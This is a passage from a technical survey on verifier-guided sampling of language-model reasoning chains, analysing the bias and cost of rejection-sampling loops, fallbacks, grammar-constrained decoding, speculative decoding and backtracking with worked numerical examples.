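If the target raises the chain weight to a power $\alpha$, the power applies to each score inside the expectation. Fadeeva and colleagues cannot compute that expectation, so they train a predictor $\hat{Q}$ of the probability of reaching the right final answer and use $(r\hat{Q})^{\alpha}$ as the weight. With $\alpha = 1$, this weight matches the exact rule if $\hat{Q}$ equals the expected future score.

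With a larger $\alpha$ the two can differ greatly, because averaging scores raised to the power $\alpha$ generally gives a different result from raising the average score to that power. In the two-step example the later score is always 0 or 1, so the exact future term stays at 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B whatever $\alpha$ is. At $\alpha = 10$ the exact rule starts with A 88% of the time, but sampling with the practical weight does so less than once in ten million samples. The paper's main bound on the sampling error does not cover this gap, because it assumes that the practical weight is exact. The practical weight may still give good accuracy, but it approximates a different target from the one the paper defines.

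Accepting each step with a probability equal to its process score samples the whole chain exactly if the score is the true value of the prefix ending in that step. Let $\tau$ be 1 for chains with the right final answer and 0 for the rest. The value of a prefix is then the probability that the base model will reach the right answer from it. Soft labels from repeated completions estimate this probability, as long as the base model itself writes the completions. If the score measures only whether the step is correct, the same acceptance loop is biased, however accurate the score is.

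### Which of the two the Qwen verifier estimates

LATTS and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency take their step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so which case applies depends on how that model was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained it as a classifier on hard labels from eight completions, after removing solutions where the language-model judge disagreed with those labels about the first error.

This procedure discards most of the information about value. In the two-step example, the chance of finishing well is 10% after A and 80% after B. A hard label would be positive 57% of the time for A and almost always for B, so an eightfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The filter discards even more. If a step is correct but all eight completions fail, the hard label conflicts with the judge's label, and the filter removes the solution from the training set.

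Zhang and colleagues wanted this result because they were training a judge of the current step, not a value model. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, both for finding errors and for choosing among complete solutions. Performance also fell as they raised the share of successful completions required for a positive label. One of their explanations is that entirely correct steps can get soft labels below 1, which makes it harder for the verifier to separate good steps from bad ones. However, those lower labels carry the information needed to estimate $V^*$.

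One of their tests helps distinguish the two quantities, using solutions that contain a faulty step but end in the right answer. A verifier that predicts future success can reasonably give such a solution a high score, but one that measures step correctness should give the faulty step a low score. The Qwen verifier found the error in 53.9% of these cases, averaged over four benchmarks. A verifier from the Math-Shepherd project, trained only on completions, found it in 13.9%. The Qwen scores are thus closer to step correctness than to value, so LATTS with this verifier has the $1/Z$ bias.

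The predictor $\hat{Q}$ in Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency supplies the missing information about the future, but multiplying it by the step score introduces a smaller problem by counting a mistake in the newest step twice. Fadeeva and colleagues train $\hat{Q}$ on completions of the whole prefix, including that step, so the mistake already lowers $\hat{Q}$. Suppose a step has a 50% chance of being right, a right step always leads to the right answer, and a wrong one never does. The exact weight is 0.5, but an accurate step score and an accurate $\hat{Q}$ are each 0.5, so their product is 0.25.

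### What retrying and restarting cost

One can sample from the chain-level target with step scores alone by accepting each step with a probability equal to its score and discarding the whole chain as soon as one step is rejected. A chain survives with probability $\tau(S)$, exactly as in whole-chain rejection, except that failed attempts end early. This method differs from the LATTS loop only in what happens after a rejection, but it takes far more computation.

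Suppose a chain has 20 steps and the acceptance rate is 1/2 after every prefix. If the loop retries a rejected step, each step takes two proposals on average, so the chain takes 40.

For restarting, let $E_t$ be the average number of proposals needed to get $t$ accepted steps in a row. The sampler must first get $t-1$ of them and then make one more proposal, which fails half the time and sends it back to the beginning:

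$$E_t = E_{t-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_t = 2E_{t-1} + 2.$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this gives $E_{20} = 2^{21} - 2 = 2{,}097{,}150$.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case with the same acceptance rate. A base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only valid output is a string of $D$ zeros. Sampling complete strings until one is valid takes $D \cdot 2^D$ calls to the model on average, while checking each token and redrawing only the rejected ones takes $2D$. With $D = 20$, sampling complete strings takes even more calls than restarting at the first rejection, because each attempt runs to the end even if its first token is wrong.

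| After a rejected step | Average proposals for 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Try the step again | 40 |
| Restart the chain at once | 2.1 million |
| Finish the chain, then start another | 21 million |

All three methods are exact here because every chain has the same product of acceptance rates. If the rates differ between prefixes, retrying becomes biased, while restarting stays exact.

Rohatgi and colleagues describe these costs through coverage, the largest ratio between a target probability and the corresponding base-model probability. It has a version for whole chains and one for single steps:

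$$C_{\text{chain}} = \max_{S} \frac{q(S \mid x)}{p(S \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{step}} = \max_{t,\, s_{\le t}} \frac{q(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}.$$

Whole-chain rejection needs the fewest chains when it scales the weights so that the largest equals 1. Its acceptance rate is then $Z_{\text{chain}} / \max \tau = 1/C_{\text{chain}}$, so it needs $C_{\text{chain}}$ complete chains on average. Step-by-step rejection with the true value function needs at most about $C_{\text{step}}$ proposals per step, or $C_{\text{step}} \times T$ for the chain, apart from logarithmic factors. In the 20-step case, step coverage is 2 and chain coverage is $2^{20}$, because each step is twice as likely under the target as under the base model and these factors multiply along the chain.

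Rohatgi and colleagues also state that step coverage never exceeds chain coverage, but the two-step example is an exception. Its largest chain ratio is $0.9/0.285$, or about 3.2, but after A the target always picks a step with base-model probability 0.1, a ratio of 10. This has little effect here because the target starts with A only 16% of the time, but it shows that one rare prefix can dominate a worst-case measure.

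The same difficulty comes up with real language models. In one test, *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) has a small Qwen model write 32-token outputs, for which the step coverage for single tokens is extremely large and practically impossible to compute. The paper instead uses the KL divergence of the target from the base model. By the chain rule, this is the sum over tokens of the average log ratio between target and base-model probabilities. The average is over outputs from the target, so prefixes that are rare under the target have little effect on it.

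None of these figures includes the work needed to obtain the value function. Botta and colleagues use the knapsack problem to prove that generating a valid output can be very hard without a process verifier. Given a list of $D$ whole numbers, the task is to choose some that add up to a given total, recording the choice as a string of zeros and ones. Checking a finished string is easy, but finding a valid one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A verifier that could determine whether any prefix has a valid completion would make the problem easy, because one could then build the string digit by digit with at most $2D$ checks. The proof therefore implies that computing such a verifier's answers is also hard. The true value function contains at least as much information as those answers, because a prefix has a valid completion exactly when its value is positive.

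In practice, researchers use sampled completions to train a model that estimates the value. Rohatgi and colleagues, for example, minimise the squared difference between the estimate and the final weight. A later section explains how deleting accepted steps can make up for errors in this estimate.

### The same bias in grammar-constrained decoding

Researchers had already found this bias in software that makes language models produce valid JSON or program code. The usual technique checks every possible next token against a grammar, blocks those that would make a valid output impossible, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is the step-level target with a score of 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one. A finished output always follows the grammar, but its probability can be wrong.

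Botta and colleagues prove that a perfect yes-or-no verifier doesn't prevent the bias. In their example, the valid outputs are all binary strings of length $D$ that contain at least one 0, and the base model chooses each digit with equal probability. The verifier accepts every prefix shorter than $D$, because each can still be completed to a valid string. If the first $D-1$ digits are all 1, the last one has to be 0, so this string comes out twice as often as any other valid string, although all of them should be equally likely. The bias is tiny here, with a total variation distance of about one in a million for $D = 20$.

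The bias can also be large enough to make a model disregard its prompt. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, which the model produced about 90% of the time. When a grammar restricted the output to 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1, only 30% of outputs ended in 1. The model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to finish 00000. In the paper's illustration of the probabilities, the unconstrained model would write exactly 00000 and stop about twice in ten billion attempts. The paper calls the value function in this setting "expected future grammaticality", and blocking tokens amounts to replacing every positive value with 1.

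*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) makes the same point with 17 valid strings that are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. In the grammar above, which also has 17 strings, a model that chose digits by tossing a fair coin would instead write 00000 half the time.

An example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows how the bias can distort ordinary text. They asked a small Qwen model for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", and only 6 of 10,000 unconstrained attempts succeeded. When they blocked the forbidden tokens, the model wrote one story about buying "two hamburgars", probably because it had begun a word that it could not finish correctly. Under the chain-level target, that beginning would have a low value, so most samples would use another word.

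Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured how far Qwen3-8B's constrained outputs were from the correct distribution. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the total variation distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. On strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. Without constraints, the model had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid bracket string. They also prove that blocking tokens gives the exact next-token distribution only if all allowed tokens have the same probability of leading to a valid output. This is the same condition as a constant $Q$ in the rule for reasoning steps.

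Their paper is mainly about speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. The acceptance test reproduces whatever target distribution it is given, so if the target was made by blocking tokens, the output has the same bias. Uscidda and colleagues describe LATTS as speculative decoding over reasoning steps. It is biased in a similar way, because even exact sampling from its step-level targets gives the wrong distribution over chains.

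The missing values can be computed for small grammars. Nie and colleagues did so for their JSON formats and reduced the distance to zero, up to rounding error. In a separate test on brackets, the distance was 0.418 with blocking alone, 0.359 when they looked one token ahead, and 0.014 with exact values. They prove that exact computation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the type that describes most programming languages. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

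Park, Wang and colleagues instead improve the values from one sample to the next. Their algorithm starts by giving every allowed prefix a value of 1. After each sample, it works backwards from the end and lowers the value of each of the sample's prefixes to account for the tokens that the grammar blocked. A single sample of 00000 lowers the value of the prefix 0 from 1 to less than one in a billion, so the next sample almost always starts with 1. Park, Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values. The method learns only about prefixes it has visited, which suits short structured outputs. Two samples of a free-text reasoning step rarely match word for word, so a value function for reasoning has to generalise to prefixes it has never seen.

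## The acceptance loop and its trial limit

The results so far assume that the sampler can keep proposing steps until one passes. Real systems allow only a fixed number of trials per step, and what they do when none passes changes the distribution of their outputs.

### The LATTS loop

LATTS starts from an empty chain and adds one step at a time:

1. The base model writes a candidate for the next step.
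2. The verifier scores the candidate, and the function $f$ turns the score into an acceptance probability.
3. The program draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. If $u < f(r)$, it adds the candidate to the chain and moves on to the next step.
4. Otherwise it discards the candidate and returns to the first line with the same prefix.
5. After $M$ rejections in a row, it carries out a fallback.

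The loop ends when the chain contains a final answer or reaches a maximum length. By default, Uscidda and colleagues set $M = 32$, use backtracking as the fallback, and allow at most eight fallbacks. They limit fallbacks to prevent endless loops, so the limit has to apply to the whole chain. Their pseudocode instead resets the count at every step, which would make the limit useless.

Their measure of local difficulty is $\Delta = 1 - Z$, where $Z$ is the acceptance rate after the current prefix, so the average number of trials is $1/Z = 1/(1-\Delta)$. A step with a difficulty of 0.5 takes two trials on average, and one with a difficulty of 0.9 takes ten. The program doesn't need to estimate $\Delta$, because each rejection automatically leads to another trial. A high $\Delta$ means only that the verifier rejects most of what this base model proposes. This can happen because a calculation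 is hard or because the verifier gives low scores to an unusual but correct approach.

Uscidda and colleagues print a full run on a problem from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The task is to compute $f(-2)+f(-1)+f(0)$ for the function $f(x) = (3x-2)/(x-2)$. The run uses a hard threshold of 0.5, so the random number plays no part. The first five candidates all pass, with scores between 0.96 and 1. They find the three values, 2, 5/3 and 1, write down the sum, and convert 2 to 6/3. The sixth step is the sum that the first section used as an example, and it takes three trials:

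| Candidate for step 6 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6/3 + 5/3 + 1 = 12/3 | 0.11 | Rejected |
| The same sum, simplified to 4 | 0.06 | Rejected |
| 6/3 + 5/3 + 3/3 = 14/3 | 0.95 | Accepted |

Both rejected candidates add 1 as if it were 1/3. The fifth step made this mistake easier by converting the 2 to thirds but not the 1, although that step is correct and scored 0.96. If the run had used raw scores instead of a threshold, it would have accepted one of the two wrong sums about 17% of the time.

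### When every trial fails

All $M$ trials fail with probability $(1-Z)^M$. If one succeeds, the accepted step still follows the step-level target exactly. For a step $s$, the sum from the proof of rejection sampling now stops after $M$ trials:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} (1-Z)^{j-1}\, p(s)\, w(s) = \big(1-(1-Z)^M\big)\, \frac{p(s)\,w(s)}{Z}.$$

Here $w(s)$ is the acceptance probability, and the prefix is left out to keep the formula short. The fraction on the right is the step-level target $q_t(s)$. If the fallback returns a step from some distribution $b$, the next step therefore follows the mixture

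$$\big(1-(1-Z)^M\big)\, q_t + (1-Z)^M\, b.$$

The total variation distance between this mixture and $q_t$ is $(1-Z)^M$ times the distance between $b$ and $q_t$, so it is at most $(1-Z)^M$. The limit also reduces the average number of trials from $1/Z$ to $(1-(1-Z)^M)/Z$, which approaches $M$ on the hardest steps, where $Z$ is close to 0.

| Acceptance rate $Z$ | Average trials, no limit | Average trials, $M=32$ | All 32 trials fail | All 5 trials fail |
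|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Less than one in a billion | 3% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.7 | 3% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 16 | 19% | 77% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 24 | 52% | 90% |

With 32 trials, the limit hardly matters until the acceptance rate falls to about one in ten. Below that, use of the fallback quickly becomes routine. Reducing the failure rate to 1% at an acceptance rate of $Z = 0.02$ would take 228 trials. Small failure rates also add up along a chain. If ten steps each have an acceptance rate of 0.1, about 29% of chains reach the fallback at least once.

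*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a more general bound that also covers weights above the cap used in the acceptance test. The bound's first term measures how much of the target lies above the cap, and its second accounts for the chance that no sample passes. In LATTS the first term is zero because an acceptance probability never exceeds 1.

### Four fallbacks

Uscidda and colleagues compare four things the program can do after $M$ rejections. STOP ends the chain and returns a default answer such as "I don't know". RESTART deletes the whole chain and begins again. BACKTRACK deletes only the previous step and samples it again. MAX keeps the rejected candidate with the highest score and continues the chain.

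STOP and RESTART both throw away chains that get stuck, and this has a useful side effect. Suppose RESTART may run as often as it needs to. A finished chain then has probability proportional to

$$p(S \mid x)\,\tau(S)\, \prod_{t} \frac{1-\big(1-Z(x,s_{<t})\big)^M}{Z(x,s_{<t})},$$

where $\tau(S)$ is now the product of the acceptance probabilities. With $M = 1$, every factor in the last product is 1, and the result is the chain-level target. As $M$ grows, the factors approach $1/Z$, which is the bias of unlimited retrying. The trial limit thus moves the sampler between the two targets. In the two-step example of the previous section, the chain-level target starts with A 15.8% of the time and unlimited retrying does so 60% of the time. With restarts, the figure is 38% for $M = 5$ and 59% for $M = 32$. So a limit of 32 corrects almost none of the bias here.

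A smaller limit corrects more but requires more proposals. For 20 steps with an acceptance rate of 1/2, restarting after every rejection takes about 2.1 million proposals. Restarting after five rejections in a row takes 55 on average, not far above the 40 needed with unlimited retries. The number of proposals rises steeply again if the acceptance rate is lower, and with the default limit of eight fallbacks, LATTS would often run out of restarts. BACKTRACK also abandons bad prefixes but keeps most of the chain. The next section derives the distribution it produces.

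MAX always finishes, but it replaces sampling with maximisation, mainly on the hard steps, where all the trials tend to fail. Suppose the base model writes an ordinary step 95% of the time, with a score of 0.02, and an unusual one 5% of the time, with a score of 0.04. Under the step-level target with raw scores, the unusual step has a probability of 9.5%. All 32 trials fail about half the time, and when they do, the rejected candidates usually include at least one unusual step, which MAX then picks. Overall, the loop returns the unusual step 45% of the time. Both scores are low, and the 0.02 gap between them may be nothing but noise.

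Rowan and Khisti (2026) explain in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* that picking the highest-scoring of N candidates does not guarantee closeness to a tilted target. As N grows, this method also becomes more prone to reward hacking, which means finding poor outputs that score well. Picking a candidate with probability proportional to its weight does guarantee closeness, because the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the target is at most $\log(1 + v/N)$, where $v$ is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean.

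With a hard threshold, MAX departs from the target more clearly, because every rejected candidate has probability zero under the target. Its distance from the target is exactly $(1-Z)^M$.

Uscidda and colleagues compared the fallbacks on MATH500 with a threshold of 0.99, one chain per problem and a limit of 32. They varied the number of fallbacks allowed for BACKTRACK and RESTART. BACKTRACK was consistently more accurate than RESTART and used fewer tokens. STOP and MAX used fewer tokens than both but were less accurate. STOP's lower accuracy is expected because it answers "I don't know" whenever it gets stuck, which counts as wrong.

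This comparison covers only one threshold, chosen because it causes many rejections. Even there, the fallback may not be very common. Uscidda and colleagues report about 20 verifier calls per problem on MATH500 at this threshold. If each candidate counts as one call, a single fallback requires at least 32 calls, so at most about 60% of the problems can have used the fallback, and probably far fewer did.

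### Resampling the rejected candidates

Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency keeps the rejected candidates and draws one of them at random. Fadeeva and colleagues accept a proposed step with probability

$$w(s_t) = \big(r(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\; \hat{Q}(x, s_{\le t})\big)^{\alpha},$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is their trained estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer. They allow five proposals per step. If all five fail, the program chooses candidate $j$ with probability proportional to $w_j/(1-w_j)$. It writes five chains independently in this way and returns the most common answer.

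The weight $w/(1-w)$ looks odd at first, since the target is proportional to $p \times w$. But rejected candidates no longer follow $p$. A candidate ends up in the rejected pool only if it fails its test, so the pool follows

$$\frac{p(s)\,(1-w(s))}{1-Z}.$$

This pool has too few good steps, because the loop would have accepted most of them. Multiplying by $w/(1-w)$ cancels the factor $1-w$ and leaves the required $p \times w$. This is importance resampling, which draws from a pool that follows one distribution, using weights that correct it towards another.

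For example, take two steps that the base model writes equally often, with acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first should be chosen nine times as often as the second, but among rejected candidates the second is nine times as common. Choosing among these in proportion to $w$ would therefore give even odds. The weights $w/(1-w)$ are 9 and 1/9, a ratio of 81 to 1, which restores the target ratio of 9 to 1. In the example used for MAX above, this fallback would return the unusual step 9.4% of the time overall, almost exactly the right share.

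The correction is only approximate when the pool is small. With a limit of one proposal, the program would keep that proposal whether or not it passed, so the verifier would have no effect. The correction also does not work with a hard threshold, because every rejected candidate would have a weight of zero.

The paper's main theorem bounds the remaining error for a single step:

$$d_{\text{TV}} \le B\, \frac{(1-Z)^M}{M}.$$

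Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance from the target for that step, and $B$ is a constant independent of $M$. The factor $(1-Z)^M$ is the chance of reaching the fallback, and $B/M$ bounds the error of resampling from $M$ candidates. The proof assumes that $Z$ is positive, that every acceptance probability lies between some $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, and that the weight $w$ is exactly correct for the target.

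The theorem shows that the error goes to zero as the number of proposals grows, but it gives no useful guarantee at five. Any fallback already satisfies $d_{\text{TV}} \le (1-Z)^M$, so with five proposals the theorem adds something only if $B$ is below 5. The constant $B$ depends on how uneven the weights $w/(1-w)$ are, and the proof bounds this using $((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)^3$, which is nearly a million for $\epsilon = 0.01$. With $\alpha = 20$, a step for which $r\hat{Q}$ is 0.5 has an acceptance probability of about one in a million, which raises that expression above $10^{17}$.

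As the previous section explained, the last assumption fails for $\alpha$ above 1. The practical weight then favours prefixes with steady future scores over those that might score very high. Suppose the future score is 0 or 1 with equal probability after the first prefix, and always 0.6 after the second. With $\alpha = 10$, the exact rule favours the first by 83 to 1, while the practical weight favours the second by 6 to 1.

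Fadeeva and colleagues also measured how often their decoder reaches the fallback, using a small Qwen model for mathematics:

| $\alpha$ | MATH | OlympiadBench | CommonsenseQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 44% | 64% | 46% |
| 5 | 17% | 74% | 78% | 62% |
| 10 | 20% | 81% | 83% | 67% |
| 20 | 26% | 85% | 86% | 71% |

The paper describes the fallback as relatively infrequent, but 46% of steps reach it. Based on the average number of steps, a chain at $\alpha = 1$ uses the fallback about once on MATH and six times on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. The exact sampling loop therefore produces only slightly more than half of the steps, and importance resampling from five candidates produces the rest. If every step had the same acceptance rate, a 46% failure rate would mean $Z \approx 0.14$, and about 30 proposals per step would reduce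 failures to 1%. Since acceptance rates vary, the hard steps would need more.

The fallback also behaves much like MAX when $\alpha$ is large. For two candidates with $r\hat{Q}$ of 0.95 and 0.8, the weights $w/(1-w)$ differ by a factor of about 48 at $\alpha = 20$, so the fallback nearly always picks the higher-scoring one. This partly matches the target, which also concentrates on the highest scores. But with only five candidates, the result depends heavily on which ones the base model generated.

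Fadeeva and colleagues extend the theorem to whole chains by adding up the errors of the steps. They separately bound the effect of verifier errors on the chain-level target. If every chain's log score is within $\eta$ of its ideal value, the target moves by at most $\tanh(\alpha\eta/2)$ in total variation distance. For scores that are off by about 10%, this bound is 0.05 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.46 at $\alpha = 10$. Drawing more proposals does not reduce this error, because it only brings the sampler closer to the wrong target.

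### Testing candidates in batches

Proposing one step at a time saves tokens but wastes time on hardware that can generate many candidates at once. Uscidda and colleagues therefore describe a batched version of LATTS, which generates $H$ candidates in parallel and draws a separate random number for each. If at least one candidate passes, it keeps the one with the highest verifier score in the whole batch. Otherwise it generates another batch, until it has used all $M$ trials.

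A candidate now also has to beat the rest of its batch, so this is no longer rejection sampling. The example from the first section shows the effect. Its outcomes, A, B and C, had base-model probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and acceptance probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.

| Batch size $H$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the exact target) | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| 4 | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| 8 | 1% | 41% | 58% |
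| 32 | Almost 0% | 3% | 97% |

At a batch size of 8, the rare outcome with the top score has already overtaken B. The problem remains with a hard threshold, because the target then requires a random choice among the passing candidates, while the batch rule takes the best one. If the batch contains all $M$ trials and the fallback is MAX, the acceptance test has no effect, because the program returns the highest-scoring candidate whether or not any passed. Uscidda and colleagues point out that this is step-level best-of-N.

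The program can keep the speed without the bias by numbering the candidates in a batch and keeping the first one that passes. The result is the same as if it had proposed them one by one, and it needs exactly as many batches as the biased method.

Small batches save a good deal of time. Uscidda and colleagues count the rounds of parallel generation needed per step. A batch size of 2 was enough to bring the average below two rounds at a threshold of 0.5, while a threshold of 0.99 required a batch size of 8. These savings depend only on whether any candidate in the batch passes, so keeping the first passing candidate would save nearly as much.

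### Handing rejected steps to a stronger model

Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, used speculative decoding to speed up Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by 2 to 2.5 times. This works because a large model can score several tokens from a small draft model in about the time it takes to generate one.

Let $d$ be the draft model's distribution over the next token and $g$ the large model's. The program accepts a drafted token $y$ with probability $\min(1, g(y)/d(y))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the residual distribution instead of trying again. The residual distribution is proportional to $\max(0, g(y)-d(y))$.

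Suppose the draft model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the large model gives each 0.5. The program accepts a drafted A with probability 0.5/0.8, so A is drafted and accepted 50% of the time. It always accepts a drafted B, which adds another 20%. The remaining 30% are rejections, and the residual assigns all of them to B. Both tokens therefore come out 50% of the time, matching the large model's probabilities. If the program instead drew replacements from the large model's distribution, A would come out 65% of the time. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this approximate version is also widely used.

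One trial is therefore enough for an exact result, so no trial limit is needed. LATTS can't use the same method. Its accepted steps already follow the step-level target, so an exact fallback would have to follow that target too, and the only way to sample from it is to run the loop again. Computing a residual isn't an option either, because there are too many possible steps to list.

Liao, Xu and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025). A small model drafts a reasoning step, and a process reward model scores it. If the step fails, a larger model writes a replacement, and the program keeps it without checking its score. This is a loop with $M = 1$ and a much better fallback. *Vanguard* (2026) describes a more general scheme in which the small model may draft several candidates before the large one takes over.

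With $f$ as the acceptance function, the next step follows the mixture

$$f(r(s))\,d(s) + (1-Z)\,g(s), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[f(r(s))\big].$$

A share $Z$ of the steps comes from the draft model reweighted by the verifier, and the rest from the unmodified large model. The resulting mixture is close to the reweighted draft model on easy steps and to the large model on hard ones, but it is neither model's tilted distribution. Liao and colleagues accept this bias deliberately, since an exact method would reject good steps just because the large model would have phrased them differently. They prove only that the average score is at least as high as the draft model's, provided that the large model's average is too. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) point out in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* that, in the worst case, this means no improvement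 over the draft model.

With a threshold of 0.7, the draft model solved 48% of the MATH500 questions without help from the large one. Using a 7-billion-parameter draft model and a 72-billion-parameter large model, Liao and colleagues reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the large model alone, with about 4.4 times less computation. But they ran both models greedily, always taking the most likely token, so the draft model had only one possible step after each prefix. This leaves little randomness for the mixture formula to describe. It also makes retrying pointless, because the draft model would write the same step again.

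Liao and colleagues also prove that a hard threshold gives the highest average score when there is a budget for calls to the large model. They choose the highest threshold that the budget allows, but this can be too high. Let $\mu$ be the large model's average score after a given prefix. The average score of the mixture is

$$\mu + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[f(r(s))\,(r(s)-\mu)\big],$$

so accepting a draft step helps only when its score is above $\mu$. The best threshold is therefore $\mu$, or something lower if the budget is tight. In their own experiments, accuracy peaked at a threshold of 0.7 and then fell slightly. *Arbitrage* (2025) makes a similar criticism: a fixed threshold calls the large model whenever the draft scores badly, even if the large model would do no better. It proposes basing the decision on the large model's expected advantage instead.

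Geuter and colleagues try to recover a definite target, namely the large model's distribution times $\exp(\beta r)$. Their program drafts $n$ steps with the small model and picks one with probability proportional to

$$\exp(\beta r(s))\,\frac{g(s)}{d(s)}.$$

The ratio $g/d$ corrects for the small model having written the candidates, and the large model can compute $g$ without writing anything. If the chosen step's corrected score is low, the large model writes $n$ candidates of its own, and the program picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$.

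The accompanying theorem gives a number of drafts that is enough to bring the selection rule, without this final check, within a given KL divergence of the target. The number grows with $e^{2\beta}$ when scores lie between 0 and 1. Rowan and Khisti report that the experiments used $\beta = 20$. At that setting, the theorem would require more than $10^{17}$ drafts per step to guarantee a KL divergence of at most 1, even if the two models were identical. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but as with the theorem for Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, the guarantee does not cover the settings people use.

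## Backtracking: deleting steps to correct earlier choices

Backtracking lets a sampler delete steps from a prefix that scored well but turns out to have few good continuations. The rule for when to delete steps, and how many, affects both the compute required and the distribution of the finished chains.

### What simple backtracking samples

By default, LATTS deletes one step after $M$ rejections in a row. In the two-step example, the first step comes from its step-level target, which picks A 60% of the time. The sampler then keeps that step only if one of the next $M$ trials succeeds. A first step $s_1$ therefore appears in the finished chain with probability proportional to

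$$q_1(s_1)\,\big[1-(1-Z(s_1))^M\big],$$

where $Z(s_1)$ is the acceptance rate after it, 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B.

| Trial limit $M$ | Share of chains that start with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% (the chain-level target) |
| 4 | 34% |
| 32 | 59% |
| No limit | 60% |

With only two steps, deleting one step empties the chain, so backtracking gives the same distribution as restarting. Almost all of the bias remains at the LATTS default of 32, so BACKTRACK's higher accuracy than RESTART in the LATTS experiments probably comes from saved computation and not from a better distribution.

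With three or more steps, the two methods differ. Let $M = 1$, and let $u$ be the probability that the sampler finishes a chain before it deletes the last step of the current prefix. The next proposal can fail, which has probability $1-Z$ and deletes that step. It can also pass and lead to a finished chain, with some probability $a$. Otherwise it passes, the sampler later deletes it, and the situation is the same as before. This gives

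$$u = \frac{a}{1-Z+a}.$$

For a chain of three steps, the value of $a$ after the first step is the expected future score $Q$. An exact sampler would weight each first step by its own score times $Q$, but this sampler uses $Q/(1-Z+Q)$ in place of $Q$.

The difference can be large. Suppose a problem has two possible openings that the base model writes equally often, and both score 1. After the first opening, the second step passes 10% of the time and the third always passes, while after the second opening these rates are swapped. Both openings lead to success 10% of the time, so each should start half of the chains. But one-step backtracking gives $u = 0.1$ for the first opening and $u = 1$ for the second, so the second starts 91% of the chains. When the third step fails after the second opening, the sampler deletes the second step and rewrites it. The rewritten step always passes, so the sampler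 never gets back to the opening.

Restarting the whole chain at every rejection gives the correct 50%. Retrying the rejected step without limit, which involves no backtracking, also gives 50% here because both openings have the same product of acceptance rates. A little backtracking can therefore be less accurate than no backtracking.

One-step backtracking takes fewer proposals than restarting because a rejection shortens the chain by only one step. For 20 steps with an acceptance rate of 1/2 and a trial limit of $M = 1$, it takes 420 proposals on average, compared with 2.1 million for restarting. If the acceptance rate falls to 0.2, the chain shrinks more often than it grows, and the average exceeds two trillion proposals. Raising the trial limit to $M = 32$ prevents this, because the chain is then more likely to grow than to shrink whenever the acceptance rate is above about 2%.

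### Backtracking with a quota

Botta and colleagues study an easier problem than sampling from a target, in which the output only has to obey a rule and have positive probability under the base model. They prove that even this can take exponentially many calls to the model. In their construction, the output must be a string of $D$ binary digits with an even number of 1s. The model writes the first $D-1$ digits at random and then chooses the last digit to make the number of 1s odd, except after one secret prefix. Trying any other prefix gives no information about the secret one, so an algorithm has to search. They state that the average number of calls is at least $2^{D-1}$, although trying the prefixes in random order takes about half that.

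A process verifier helps here only if it depends on the base model. Botta and colleagues define theirs by the rule alone, so it would accept every prefix shorter than $D$, since any such prefix can be completed to a string with an even number of 1s. The value function would solve the problem immediately, because it is positive only along the secret prefix.

Their practical algorithm writes one token at a time and checks each new prefix with a trained verifier. After a rejection, it deletes the last $B$ tokens and rewrites those positions, taking the model's most likely token at each one. It can do this up to $Q$ times per output (here $Q$ is a quota, not the expected future score). Once the quota runs out, it keeps every token the model writes.

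They first tested this on strings of 32 brackets of two types. A valid string closes every bracket with the matching type in the right order. They trained a small model on strings in which one type was rare, then asked it to complete prefixes in which that type was common. The verifier, a single linear layer applied to the model's internal representation of the prefix, needed only 792 training strings.

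On prefixes where the model had previously made a mistake, the usual sampling method completed 33% of strings correctly. Forcing the model to delete one token first raised accuracy only to 37%, but deleting eight raised it to 79%, so the mistakes evidently had causes several tokens back. Accuracy reached 92% when the trained verifier decided when to backtrack, with a quota of four backtracks and six tokens deleted each time.

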